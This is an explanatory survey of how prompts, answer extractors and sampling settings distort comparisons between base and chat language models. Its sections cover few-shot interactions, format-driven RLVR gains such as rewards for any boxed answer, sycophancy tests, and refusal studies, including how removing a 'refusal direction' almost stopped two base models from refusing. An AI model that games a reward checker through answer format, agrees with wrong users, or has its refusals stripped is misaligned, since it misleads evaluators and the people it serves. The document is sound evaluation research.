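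The chat model's lead averages 13.85 points across the two same-prompt comparisons, but its lead is not that size under either prompt. Li and Ni show how such an average can mislead, using pairs of chat models. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points without examples and led by 16.6 with two examples written into the prompt. Its average lead of 6.4 points hides its loss without examples. Across four question sets, 16 of 270 pairs changed order between prompts, and in all but one of those pairs, one model still had the higher average. Such reversals may be less common in general, because 15 of the 16 involved Llama-3.2-3B, the model that the written-in examples harmed so badly.

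Measured accuracy alone also doesn't show what causes an interaction. It is the extraction rate times the accuracy among the answers read, so the invented chat model could score 70.0% with examples in several ways. The extractor might read 94% of its answers, with 74.5% of those right, or 98% of its answers, with 71.4% of those right. Kassianik and colleagues wanted to avoid losses that would lower the extraction rate, whereas Li and Ni measured losses in the accuracy among the answers read.

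Estimating an interaction takes more questions than estimating a single score. Suppose each of the four scores is near 70% and comes from a separate sample of 1,000 questions. The 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points for one score, 4.0 for the gap between two scores and 5.7 for the interaction, which combines the errors of all four. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margins, because a hard question tends to lower every score. With only 50 questions per score, the margin for the interaction could exceed 25 points.

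### Base models ahead on GSM8K

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, measured all four scores for eight pairs of models on the school problems in GSM8K. Without examples, the base model was ahead in seven of the eight pairs, by up to 32.67 points. Eight worked examples closed most of the gap. These are the results for the five largest pairs, with the interaction calculated from their scores:

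| Model | Base, no examples | Chat, no examples | Base, eight examples | Chat, eight examples | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65% | 67.93% | 92.95% | 96.06% | +32.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72% | 67.02% | 96.21% | 97.42% | +31.91 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82% | 58.15% | 95.37% | 91.51% | +28.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59% | 69.90% | 97.12% | 95.83% | +25.40 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86% | 67.63% | 97.88% | 95.83% | +29.18 |

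Here the solved examples helped the chat models far more than the base models. The interaction is about as large as in the invented example but has the opposite sign. Munjal and colleagues conclude that post-training may change how a model's reasoning is elicited and make the model more dependent on examples.

The metric makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. All these scores are pass@20, which counts a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is

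1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.1, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance of including at least one correct answer. If the 20 attempts are all copies of one answer, the chance stays at 10%. Varied output can therefore raise pass@20 a lot without making a typical answer any better.

Munjal and colleagues generated the attempts differently for base and chat models. For base models they used CoT decoding, which starts each attempt with a different first token and then always takes the most probable next token. For chat models they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that most of the attempts are probably nearly identical.

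They also extracted answers differently for the two kinds of model. For base models, a small language model found the first final answer in the text and ignored everything after it, since base models tend to continue with new questions. Chat models had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured format, and a program repaired malformed output.

The difference in variety can't be the whole explanation, because the chat models' scores rose by 26 to 33 points with examples while their sampling settings stayed the same. The required answer format may also play a part. Without examples, the chat version of Kimi-K2 scored 67.63% on GSM8K but 94.20% on the more advanced problems in Math-500, so it probably could have solved many of the school problems it got wrong. It may have written some answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept, and the examples may have shown it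 the right form. At such a low temperature, the model would probably repeat a formatting mistake in most of its 20 attempts. Extraction rates for both prompts would help test this explanation.

The interaction removes some of these differences, but not all. If CoT decoding added ten points to a base model's score under both prompts, the subtraction would cancel them. But it would not remove the effect of a format requirement that lowers the chat model's score only when the prompt has no examples. The base models also had little room to improve. Kimi-K2's base version scored 98.86% without examples, so examples could have added at most 1.14 points. Munjal and colleagues leave applying the same sampling method to chat models for future work.

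The choice of grader changed some of their other gaps. On Math-500, the chat version of Qwen3-14B trailed the base version by 10.8 points with one grading program and by 0.8 with another. The results for small models may also contain an error. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B have exactly the same score in six of seven categories. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely, so someone may have copied one set of figures into the wrong row.

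### Averaging the weights of base and chat models

A study presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025 looked at few-shot performance between the base model and the chat model. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, took 18 pairs of open models and averaged the weights of each pair, meaning the parameters that training adjusts:

W(λ) = (1 − λ) · W(base) + λ · W(chat)

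The averaged model is the base model at λ = 0 and the chat model at λ = 1. İrsoy and colleagues moved λ from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth and tested each resulting model on 21 datasets, with one to 20 solved examples in the prompt. The averaging involved no further training.

The full chat model never had the best average score. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the best model was a mixture with λ between 0.25 and 0.75, and for the remaining pair it was the base model. The gains were modest, at most 2.5 points over the better parent model. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same benchmark whose scores they report, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new questions. But chance alone would be unlikely to put the peak in the middle of the range so consistently.

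Among the unmixed models, when the prompt included examples, the base model scored higher in nine pairs and the chat model in the other nine. The largest lead for a base model was 3.9 points, with Llama-2 70B, and the largest for a chat model was 2.2 points, with Llama-3.2 1B. The study has no scores without examples, so it cannot show whether examples help one type of model more than the other.

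The mixtures that did best with solved examples were worse than the full chat models at answering open-ended requests. İrsoy and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges each response against one from an older version of GPT-4. The mixtures' win rates were 0.93 to 16.64 points lower. A mixture closer to the chat model sometimes gave a better balance. For Llama-3 70B, λ = 0.625 raised the few-shot score by a relative 4.9% while lowering the win rate by no more than 1%.

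All the few-shot prompts in the study are plain text without chat markers, which is the usual format for a base model but not for a chat model. Part of the mixtures' advantage may therefore come from handling plain text better rather than using the examples better. Li and Ni found large differences between two placements of the same examples, so the test would be worth repeating with the examples as earlier chat turns.

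## How much of a gain from reinforcement learning is a change of answer format?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Many research groups apply it to a base model without first fine-tuning the model on conversations. They report the gain, which is the trained model's score minus the base model's. If the answer extractor misses correct answers from the base model but not from the trained one, every missed answer adds to the reported gain.

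### How a checker can teach a format

During training, the model writes several responses to each problem. A program extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

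Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The checker can reward only the answers it reads. Suppose a base model writes eight responses to the question about the train. Six reach the right answer, 320, but only two of those put it in a box, with the typesetting command `\boxed{320}`. If the checker looks only in the box, these two responses get a reward of 1 and an advantage of about 1.7. The other six get 0 and an advantage of about −0.6, although four of them are right. Training then makes the model more likely to box its answers. Once it always does, its score rises from 25% to 75% on any evaluation that also looks only in the box, with no improvement in its arithmetic.

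### Seven papers and their starting scores

In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, on seven widely shared papers. Several of these papers reported large gains from very weak training signals, such as random rewards or a single training problem. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with a reference score, taken from the official release of Alibaba's Qwen models or from a standardised evaluation by other researchers. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than the reference score. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the reference score for the untrained one.

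Chandak and colleagues suspected the answer format, the parsing of answers, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the lack of solved examples. They inferred these causes from the settings each paper described and did not rerun the tests. They conceded that Qwen's official scores came from few-shot prompts, so comparing them with a trained model's zero-shot score was not fully fair. But they argued that if RLVR improves reasoning, it should at least raise scores more than putting solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

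One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports a score of 49.4% for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3% for the same model, and two other groups had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. In *Spurious Rewards*, RLVR with correct rewards raised the model's score by 29.1 points, to 78.5%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be only 14.2 points.

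But that subtraction mixes two protocols. A reader of the essay objected that a better evaluation program might add 15 points to both models' scores, which would leave the gain unchanged. Checking this would require testing both models in the same way. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. So their comparison shows that the evidence for the gains was weak, but not how large the gains were.

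Hochlehnert and colleagues, who include Prabhu, did test both sides the same way, using other RLVR models with public weights. They ran every model with the same evaluation program and answer extractor, and chose the best sampling settings for each. These are the results for models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME 2025 is a competition held after the base model's release.

| Model | MATH-500 | Gain over base | AIME 2025 |
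|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% | | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | +12.6 | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | +12.2 | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | +15.1 | 8.8% |
| Qwen's own chat version | 82.9% | +18.6 | 10.7% |

RLVR therefore still raised the MATH-500 score by 12 to 15 points, about half of the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues reported, although the trained models were different. On AIME 2025, the RLVR models differed from the base model by at most 2 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to older benchmarks.

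They also tested models that had learned to reason from another model's written solutions before reinforcement learning. Most did not improve significantly. That would make sense if part of a base model's gain comes from learning the expected answer format, which these models already used. But these models also had less room to improve. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84.9% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning.

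### Rewarding the box alone

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for any response that had something in a box, whether or not the answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points after 300 training steps, nearly half of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

The reported gains differ between versions of the paper. Chandak and colleagues quote an early version, with gains of 16.4 points from the format reward and 28.8 from the correct reward. The June 2025 version gives 13.8 and 29.1. In February 2026 Shao and colleagues revised the abstract, which now omits the format reward but keeps the 29.1 points and a gain of 21.4 from random rewards. The gain also depends on the length of training. In the June version, the model trained with the format reward had reached 71.4% after 150 steps, a gain of 22.0 points, but later lost part of that gain.

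Other results in the paper count against attributing about half of the gain from RLVR to format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, which it cannot run. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. (One table gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of its responses contained code. The model answered 110 more problems correctly than before, and about 83 of these came from problems where it had switched from words to code.

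Shao and colleagues then gave the format reward only to responses without Python, and accuracy stopped rising. If the gain had come only from moving answers into the box, excluding Python should have made little difference.

A prompt can produce much of the same improvement without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same group, a prompt unrelated to the question raised the score by 19.4% (apparently percentage points). The prompts change how the model solves the problems, so these are not format gains in the sense of answers becoming easier to find. They also don't show that training gave the model a new skill, since a change of prompt was enough.

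The effect depends heavily on the model. The same opening sentence lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, the general model of the same size, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Random rewards rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in the programs that assign rewards, describes three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards:

- The limit that GRPO puts on each update may strengthen habits the model already has, such as writing code.
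- The model may have seen the test. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.
- Strong models may simply gain more from any such training, since other researchers also found gains outside the Qwen family.

The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, models and limits on the updates, so the survey leaves the question open.

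### The same outputs read twice

An evaluator can measure how much the extractor contributes by keeping the same outputs and changing only how a program reads them. Lyu (2026) did this in *Same Answer, New Box* with models whose weights are public. Each base model and its RLVR-trained successor answered the same questions. Lyu scored the outputs with extractors copied from public code, then with a single "fixed extractor" that Lyu wrote to treat both models alike.

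The scores give two gains, and the difference between them is the format gain:

reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, both with a public extractor

fixed-extractor gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, both with the fixed extractor

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain. To combine several comparisons, Lyu divided the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains. This keeps a comparison with a reported gain close to zero from dominating the result.

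On multiple-choice questions, the fixed extractor accepts an option letter in a box, alone on a line, or after "option", "choice" or a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it counts the response as wrong rather than dropping the question.

Lyu tested seven pairs of models, built on five base models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on up to 500 questions from each of eight sets. One of the two prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a single letter in a box, and the other did not specify a format. However, the default system message in the chat template for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its successors also asks for a box, so these models received that request with both prompts. All models chose the most probable token at each step and could write up to 2,048 tokens.

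The public extractors came from six code repositories, and four of them can read multiple-choice answers. The main result concerns three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy. Because the training rewards came from mathematics, researchers treat gains on broader tests like these as evidence that what the model learned transfers to other subjects.

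One question in ARC-Challenge asks for the average speed of a girl who has run 100 metres. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its successor from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public release of RLVR models, put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that looks only in the box gives the point to the trained model alone. These are the gains for this pair on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, with the prompt that asks for a box:

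| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
| Fixed extractor | box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then phrases and letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line "Answer:" with a letter | −1.8 |

With the first extractor in the table, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Some of the other 9.8 points also don't come from better answers. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs and 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor extracted the correct letter from 43 of those 56, worth 8.6 points, usually because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. When language models graded the full responses to a sample of 80 questions, both models scored 90.0%. For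 this pair and this test, training may have barely improved the answers.

### Most of the gain on three tests

For the main result, Lyu counted each combination of pair, test, prompt and public extractor as one comparison. A comparison was included only if its reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, at rates no more than 20 points apart. On the three tests, 100 comparisons met the reading condition. Of these, 46 also had a clearly positive reported gain, and they came from four of the seven pairs.

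The average gain in these comparisons was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The format share was therefore 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the choice of models or tests.

The cause is where the models write their answers. Across nearly all the pairs, 27% of base models' responses and 58% of trained models' responses contained a box, counting only responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer. The difference was larger (35% and 82%) on questions where neither model reached the length limit, so responses that were cut off don't explain it.

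On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, about 96% of the readable responses contained a box both before and after training, so the format gain for extractors that look only in the box was close to zero. Missed boxes are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between 49% and 64% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. This also fits the evidence from Shao and colleagues that the way the model works through a problem matters more there.

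On the three multiple-choice tests, the format share was 79% with the prompt that asks for a boxed answer and 86% with the plain prompt. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain, positive or negative, lowered the share to 75%.

Lyu also had two Claude models read 2,720 responses, with a third settling their disagreements. None of them was told which model had written a response or what the correct answer was. When the fixed extractor found a letter, their reading matched it 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all the responses, they found an answer where the extractor had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models. With these readings, the format share was 77%.

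This check supports the main result, but not decisively. Lyu set a criterion for agreement in advance, but the sample was too small to settle whether it was met. No person has read the responses, and three models from one company may share the same mistakes.

The choice of public extractor strongly affected the reported gain. When different extractors scored the same outputs, the largest and smallest gains differed by a median of 15 points across all pairs, tests and prompts. Part of this spread comes from the two simple-evals extractors, which look for a line that neither prompt requested. Without them, the median difference is about 10 points, still more than twice the average gain measured with the fixed extractor on the three tests.

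### Where the format share is small or misleading

The 82% applies mainly to extractors that look in the box first, which produced nearly all of the reported gain. Lyu chose to use most of these extractors on these tests, although the repositories they come from do not. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that look only in the box, and 56% for the one from Qwen2.5-Math, which also searches the text. An evaluator who already uses an extractor that searches the text has less of a format effect to correct for.

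Nor does the study split any published gain into format and better answers. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, using its own prompt and random sampling. Lyu did not repeat that evaluation, but did test the same two models on 500 MMLU questions with the prompt that asks for a box:

| Source of the scores | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
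| SimpleRL-Zoo paper | 38.0% | 56.6% | +18.6 |
| Lyu's outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | +3.8 |
| Lyu's outputs, box only | 24.0% | 55.8% | +31.8 |

The trained model's three scores are within 2 points of each other, while the base model's differ by almost 30 points. So the gain here depends mostly on how well the evaluation suits the base model. The table doesn't show why the published base score is 38.0%. Unread answers could be the reason, or random sampling, which may harm a base model's responses more than a trained model's.

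A third prompt gave a very different result for the same pair. In an early trial, Lyu replaced the default system message with another request for a letter in a box, and the format share on MMLU fell to 31%. The formula for measured accuracy, extraction rate times accuracy among the answers read, shows why. With the fixed extractor, the scores were

base model: 0.548 × 55.8% = 30.6%

trained model: 0.758 × 56.7% = 43.0%

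The gain of 12.4 points comes almost entirely from the extraction rate. The trained model was hardly more accurate when it gave a readable answer, but it gave readable answers more often. The format gain doesn't include this improvement, because the base model never wrote the missing answers and the fixed extractor couldn't find them. A low format share therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the gain is better reasoning, since the model may only have learned to finish with an answer.

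The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. The 82% figure is based on four pairs, all from the SimpleRL releases and all with about 7 billion parameters. The four pairs use only three different base models, and those built on Qwen models account for 98.5% of the reported gain.

For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with DAPO, a different RLVR recipe, the format share was only 2.1%. The interval was wide (−18.5% to 19.9%) but far below 82%. Lyu had decided beforehand that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The 32B model differs from the others in size, training recipe and the group that trained it, so one pair can't show which difference matters.

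When prompted to box its answers, the 32B base model did so in 99.2% of its responses, so it had almost no formatting to learn. With the plain prompt, the trained model used a box in only 14.8%. The MATH extractor could then read 3% or less of the base model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the trained model's, which gave gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points. The fixed extractor could read most of the outputs from both models and gave similar gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points, but from a different set of answers. The MATH extractor missed most of the answers, so the low format share is not evidence that it worked well. The fixed extractor's result is better evidence, and it suggests that training improved this model's answers outside mathematics.

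Training can also make answers harder to extract. Lyu ran a small trial with Llama-3.1-8B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor, using 50 questions each from ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The fixed extractor found answers in 80 of the base model's 100 responses, of which 59 were right, and in 53 of the trained model's, of which 40 were right. The trained model therefore scored 19 points lower, although it was slightly more accurate on the answers that were extracted, at 75.5% against 73.8%. The MATH extractor could not extract answers from either model and showed no change, while Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor showed a gain of 5 points. The trial failed the condition that the extraction rates be within 20 points, so it does not count towards the 82%. Without that condition, the fixed extractor could have produced a false finding about training.

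### The gain that remains

A shared extractor can't remove the effect of the prompt, which may suit one model better than the other. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a study of RLVR on mathematics. It calls a question "realized" if the model's normal output answers it correctly. When given the base model's prompt format, the trained models kept 41.4% to 50.0% of the realization measured in their native format. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that formatting explains only part of the gain. Their percentages are not comparable with the format share of 82%, because Lyu changed only the extractor, not the prompt.

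Li and colleagues also asked whether the trained models could solve problems that the base model could not reach. They called a question reachable if at least one of 200 sampled attempts was right. In four comparisons on GSM8K and DART-Math, another set of mathematics problems, normal performance rose by 1.7 to 14.7 points after RLVR, but the share of reachable questions stayed the same or fell. In each comparison, the trained model newly answered 11 to 68 of the 300 questions, and the base model had already solved every one of these in at least one attempt. The trained model also lost 6 to 24 questions that the base model had answered.

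So in these tests RLVR mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time. Unlike a format gain, this improves the answers themselves, and it can matter a lot to someone who asks only once. The standard for "reachable" is even more lenient than pass@20. A problem that a model solves on 1% of its attempts will usually count as reachable, as will one that it solves on 90%.

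Li and colleagues compared several training recipes and found that RLVR on mathematics alone reduced the number of reachable questions, while the two recipes that included supervised fine-tuning increased it.

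## What changes when the test measures behaviour instead of skill?

A test of skill has an answer key that does not depend on the prompt. The train has 320 seats whatever examples come before the question, so the examples can only help or hinder a model's attempt to reach that number. Researchers also compare base and chat models on whether they agree with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), refuse harmful requests, or choose actions that their developers would not want (misaligned choices). In these tests, the examples can change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure.

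Suppose a user writes, "A train has 8 carriages with 40 seats each. I think it has 360 seats. Do you agree?" A base model needs some sign that a reply should follow, so the evaluator adds an example in which another user miscounts the seats on a bus. But any example of a reply demonstrates behaviour as well as format. If the assistant in the example corrects the user, it demonstrates correcting people, and if it agrees, it demonstrates sycophancy. The evaluator could make the user in the example right, but the example would still show an assistant agreeing with the user.

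Leaving the examples out doesn't solve the problem, because a base model continues a text, and a text with a speaker in it implies something about who is speaking. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from "when conditioned to act as a particular persona". By this definition, a base model has no single misalignment rate, because the rate depends on which character the prompt describes. Post-training gives a chat model a default character, although a system prompt can still change how it behaves.

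### Examples that make a model agree less

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, developed a way to raise or lower sycophancy by scaling a model's internal activations. They compared it with several other methods, including putting examples in the prompt. They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. With each question, the user suggested a wrong option, for example "I think the answer is (A), but I'm curious what you think." A response counted as sycophantic if it chose that option.

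Each prompt had three or eight examples, all of the same kind. In one kind, the user had a wrong opinion and the assistant gave the correct answer anyway. In the other, the user was right and the assistant agreed. Both kinds included step-by-step reasoning.

Chen and colleagues report that examples reduced sycophancy by 13.4 points. This is a "mean maximum" decrease, the average over nine combinations of model and question set of the largest drop that any of the prompts achieved. It therefore describes the best prompt for each combination, not a typical one. (The detailed results give about 18 points by the same calculation.) The averages for each prompt, calculated from those detailed results, are more informative:

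| Examples in the prompt | Average change in sycophancy, in points | Range across the nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Three, assistant corrects the user | −8.1 | −37.9 to +13.6 |
| Eight, assistant corrects the user | −3.9 | −50.0 to +12.3 |
| Three, assistant agrees with a correct user | −10.6 | −51.7 to +8.6 |
| Eight, assistant agrees with a correct user | −13.1 | −61.2 to 0.0 |

Surprisingly, the examples of agreement reduced sycophancy more than the examples of correction, perhaps because the models copied the habit of working out the answer, which both kinds of example showed, rather than the attitude to the user. On one set, three examples of correction raised Llama's sycophancy rate from 53.1% to 66.7%. So an evaluator can't safely predict the direction of the effect by reading the examples.

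The averages also depend heavily on one combination of model and test set. Qwen's sycophancy rate on the Feedback set fell from 81.9% without examples to 20.7% with eight examples of agreement. Elsewhere in the same paper, the unmodified model's rate on this set is about 43%. If a difference in the prompt explains the gap between 43% and 81.9%, it changed the rate by almost 40 points without any examples.

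All three models had been post-trained, which gives them a default way of treating users. A base model has less of a default, so examples could well affect it more, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

### Refusals and the polite assistant

Work on refusals provides the clearest evidence for the effect of the character. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests. The base models' refusals were evidence against the assumption, held by many researchers in 2024, that models learned to refuse harmful requests only in post-training.

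A comment below the post describes a further test with Pythia-12B, an older base model whose training data is public. With only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" around the request, it refused 13% of the harmful instructions. It refused all of them when the prompt began with a description of a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", with no mention of harm or refusing. Many of the refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent": the model replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Even so, this short description raised the measured refusal rate by 87 points, about twice the average gap between the base and chat models in the main test.

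That same description is the standard system prompt of Vicuna, one of the three chat models. Kissane and colleagues removed it for Vicuna's base model, LLaMA 1 7B, because they did not want it to "cheat" by learning from the context. This precaution is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a base model refuses by itself, but it means that the gap between LLaMA and Vicuna includes the effects of both the description and post-training.

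The other two pairs had different prompts again. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat version's template. The base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its chat version's template, so Kissane and colleagues changed the second speaker's name in the template from "model" to "assistant". That made the text readable, but it also changed the character the model was writing as.

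The method of counting may also widen the gap. A program counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry", which are typical openings for chat models. It would miss a base model's refusal that read "That is against the law and you should leave him alone". Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals this way, especially from base models. They described LLaMA's refusals as short and blunt, and Vicuna's as long and moralising.

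Phrase matching can also count too many refusals, since a response may begin with an apology and then give the instructions anyway. Responses that the program doesn't count as refusals aren't always harmful either. LLaMA sometimes just repeated the request. Failing to extract an answer to a mathematics problem makes a base model look less capable, but an incoherent reply to a harmful request can make it look more likely to do harm.

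Commenters questioned whether all three models were really base models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, and the later Qwen2 had instruction data in its pretraining, so Qwen 1.5 may have had some too. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 also came out after ChatGPT, so their training text could contain its refusals. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, which is harder to explain this way because its web data predates ChatGPT's release.

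Kissane and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. Their better evidence comes from the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma almost stopped their refusals, and the direction worked even when it came from the chat model. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed in these two models, though LLaMA's refusals did not disappear in the same way.

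### Sample dialogues against a bare question

Lin and colleagues, who compared base and chat models token by token, also proposed URIAL, a prompt that lets a base model hold a conversation without further training. It consists of instructions that describe the assistant, followed by a few sample exchanges with a user. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) used URIAL to include base models in SYCON-Bench, a sycophancy test in which the user keeps pressing the model for five turns.

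The test has three parts. In 100 debates, the model must defend a position while the user repeatedly disagrees. In 200 conversations, the user asks a question based on a stereotype, and in another 200, a question based on a false premise. In both sets of conversations, the user pushes back with personal experience, doubt or supposed evidence. GPT-4o judges each reply. The main measure, Turn of Flip, is the average number of turns before the model gives in, from 0 (at once) to 5 (never).

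The six base models and their chat versions got different prompts. The chat models got a line such as "You are a helpful assistant" and the question, with no examples. The base models got an introduction describing a "helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" and four sample exchanges. These came from the other two parts of the test, to avoid giving away the answer. For the questions about stereotypes, the assistant in the samples corrects a false assumption about watermelons and contradicts a user who doubts the value of hydroelectricity. In the other two samples, it accepts the user's premise or agrees.

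Hong and colleagues mixed two sycophantic replies with two non-sycophantic ones so that the examples would not bias the model. An even mix can still bias it, because the examples show an assistant that pushes back half the time, and a base model might do so more or less often without them.

On stereotypes, the base model held out longer in five of the six pairs. Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, their term for this kind of post-training, makes models more sycophantic. They also tried other prompts on the chat models. One describes an independent thinker who values morality and includes a request for a "focus on ethical reasoning". The last column shows the results for this prompt.

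| Model | Base, URIAL | Chat, standard prompt | Chat, ethics prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.41 | 1.14 | 2.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.77 | 1.32 | 2.10 |
| Llama 8B | 1.53 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| Llama 70B | 1.99 | 1.39 | 2.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.17 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

With the ethics prompt, the chat model is ahead in four of the six pairs and close behind in the other two. This comparison isn't fair either, since the ethics prompt would probably help a base model too. But changing the prompt reverses the finding for three pairs, so the first two columns can't show what post-training did. The 70B row has the further problem that its base model is Llama 3.1 and its chat model is Llama 3.3, a later release.

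The results for false assumptions show no clear pattern. The chat model resisted them longer in four pairs, and the base model did so in the two Llama pairs.

In the debates, Hong and colleagues did not report Turn of Flip for base models, because these tended to repeat the same output from the second turn to the fifth. Instead, they reported how often a model that had defended its position in the first turn still defended it in the second. The base version of Llama 8B did so 93.9% of the time and the chat version 45.0%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 71.4% and 14.5%. The differences in the other four pairs were much smaller, and in one of them the chat model kept defending its position more often than the base model.

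This measure treats the two kinds of model alike, but a base model can pass by copying its previous reply, without resisting anything. It also leaves out every debate in which the model failed to defend its position at the start. If each model had one attempt at each of the 100 questions, the 89.06% for the base version of Qwen-2.5-72B must be 57 out of 64. Its score would then omit the other 36 debates, while the chat version's 100% may cover nearly all 100. As with unread answers, each model's own responses determine which questions count towards its score.

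Hong and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements against human ones only on replies from DeepSeek-v3, a chat model. Human readers agreed with GPT-4o on 98% of debate replies, 86% of replies about stereotypes and 81% of replies about false assumptions. It is unknown how well GPT-4o judges replies from a base model that rambles or repeats itself. For instance, if the model repeated its rejection of a stereotype, the repeat would count as another turn of resistance.

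Two older results disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic's larger models tended to repeat a user's views, even before any reinforcement learning. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reported no such tendency in OpenAI's base models. The disagreement could come from the models, which different companies trained on different data, or from the way the prompts presented the dialogue. The published results can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require testing both companies' models with identical prompts, and Anthropic has not released its base models.

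### Misaligned choices before and after post-training

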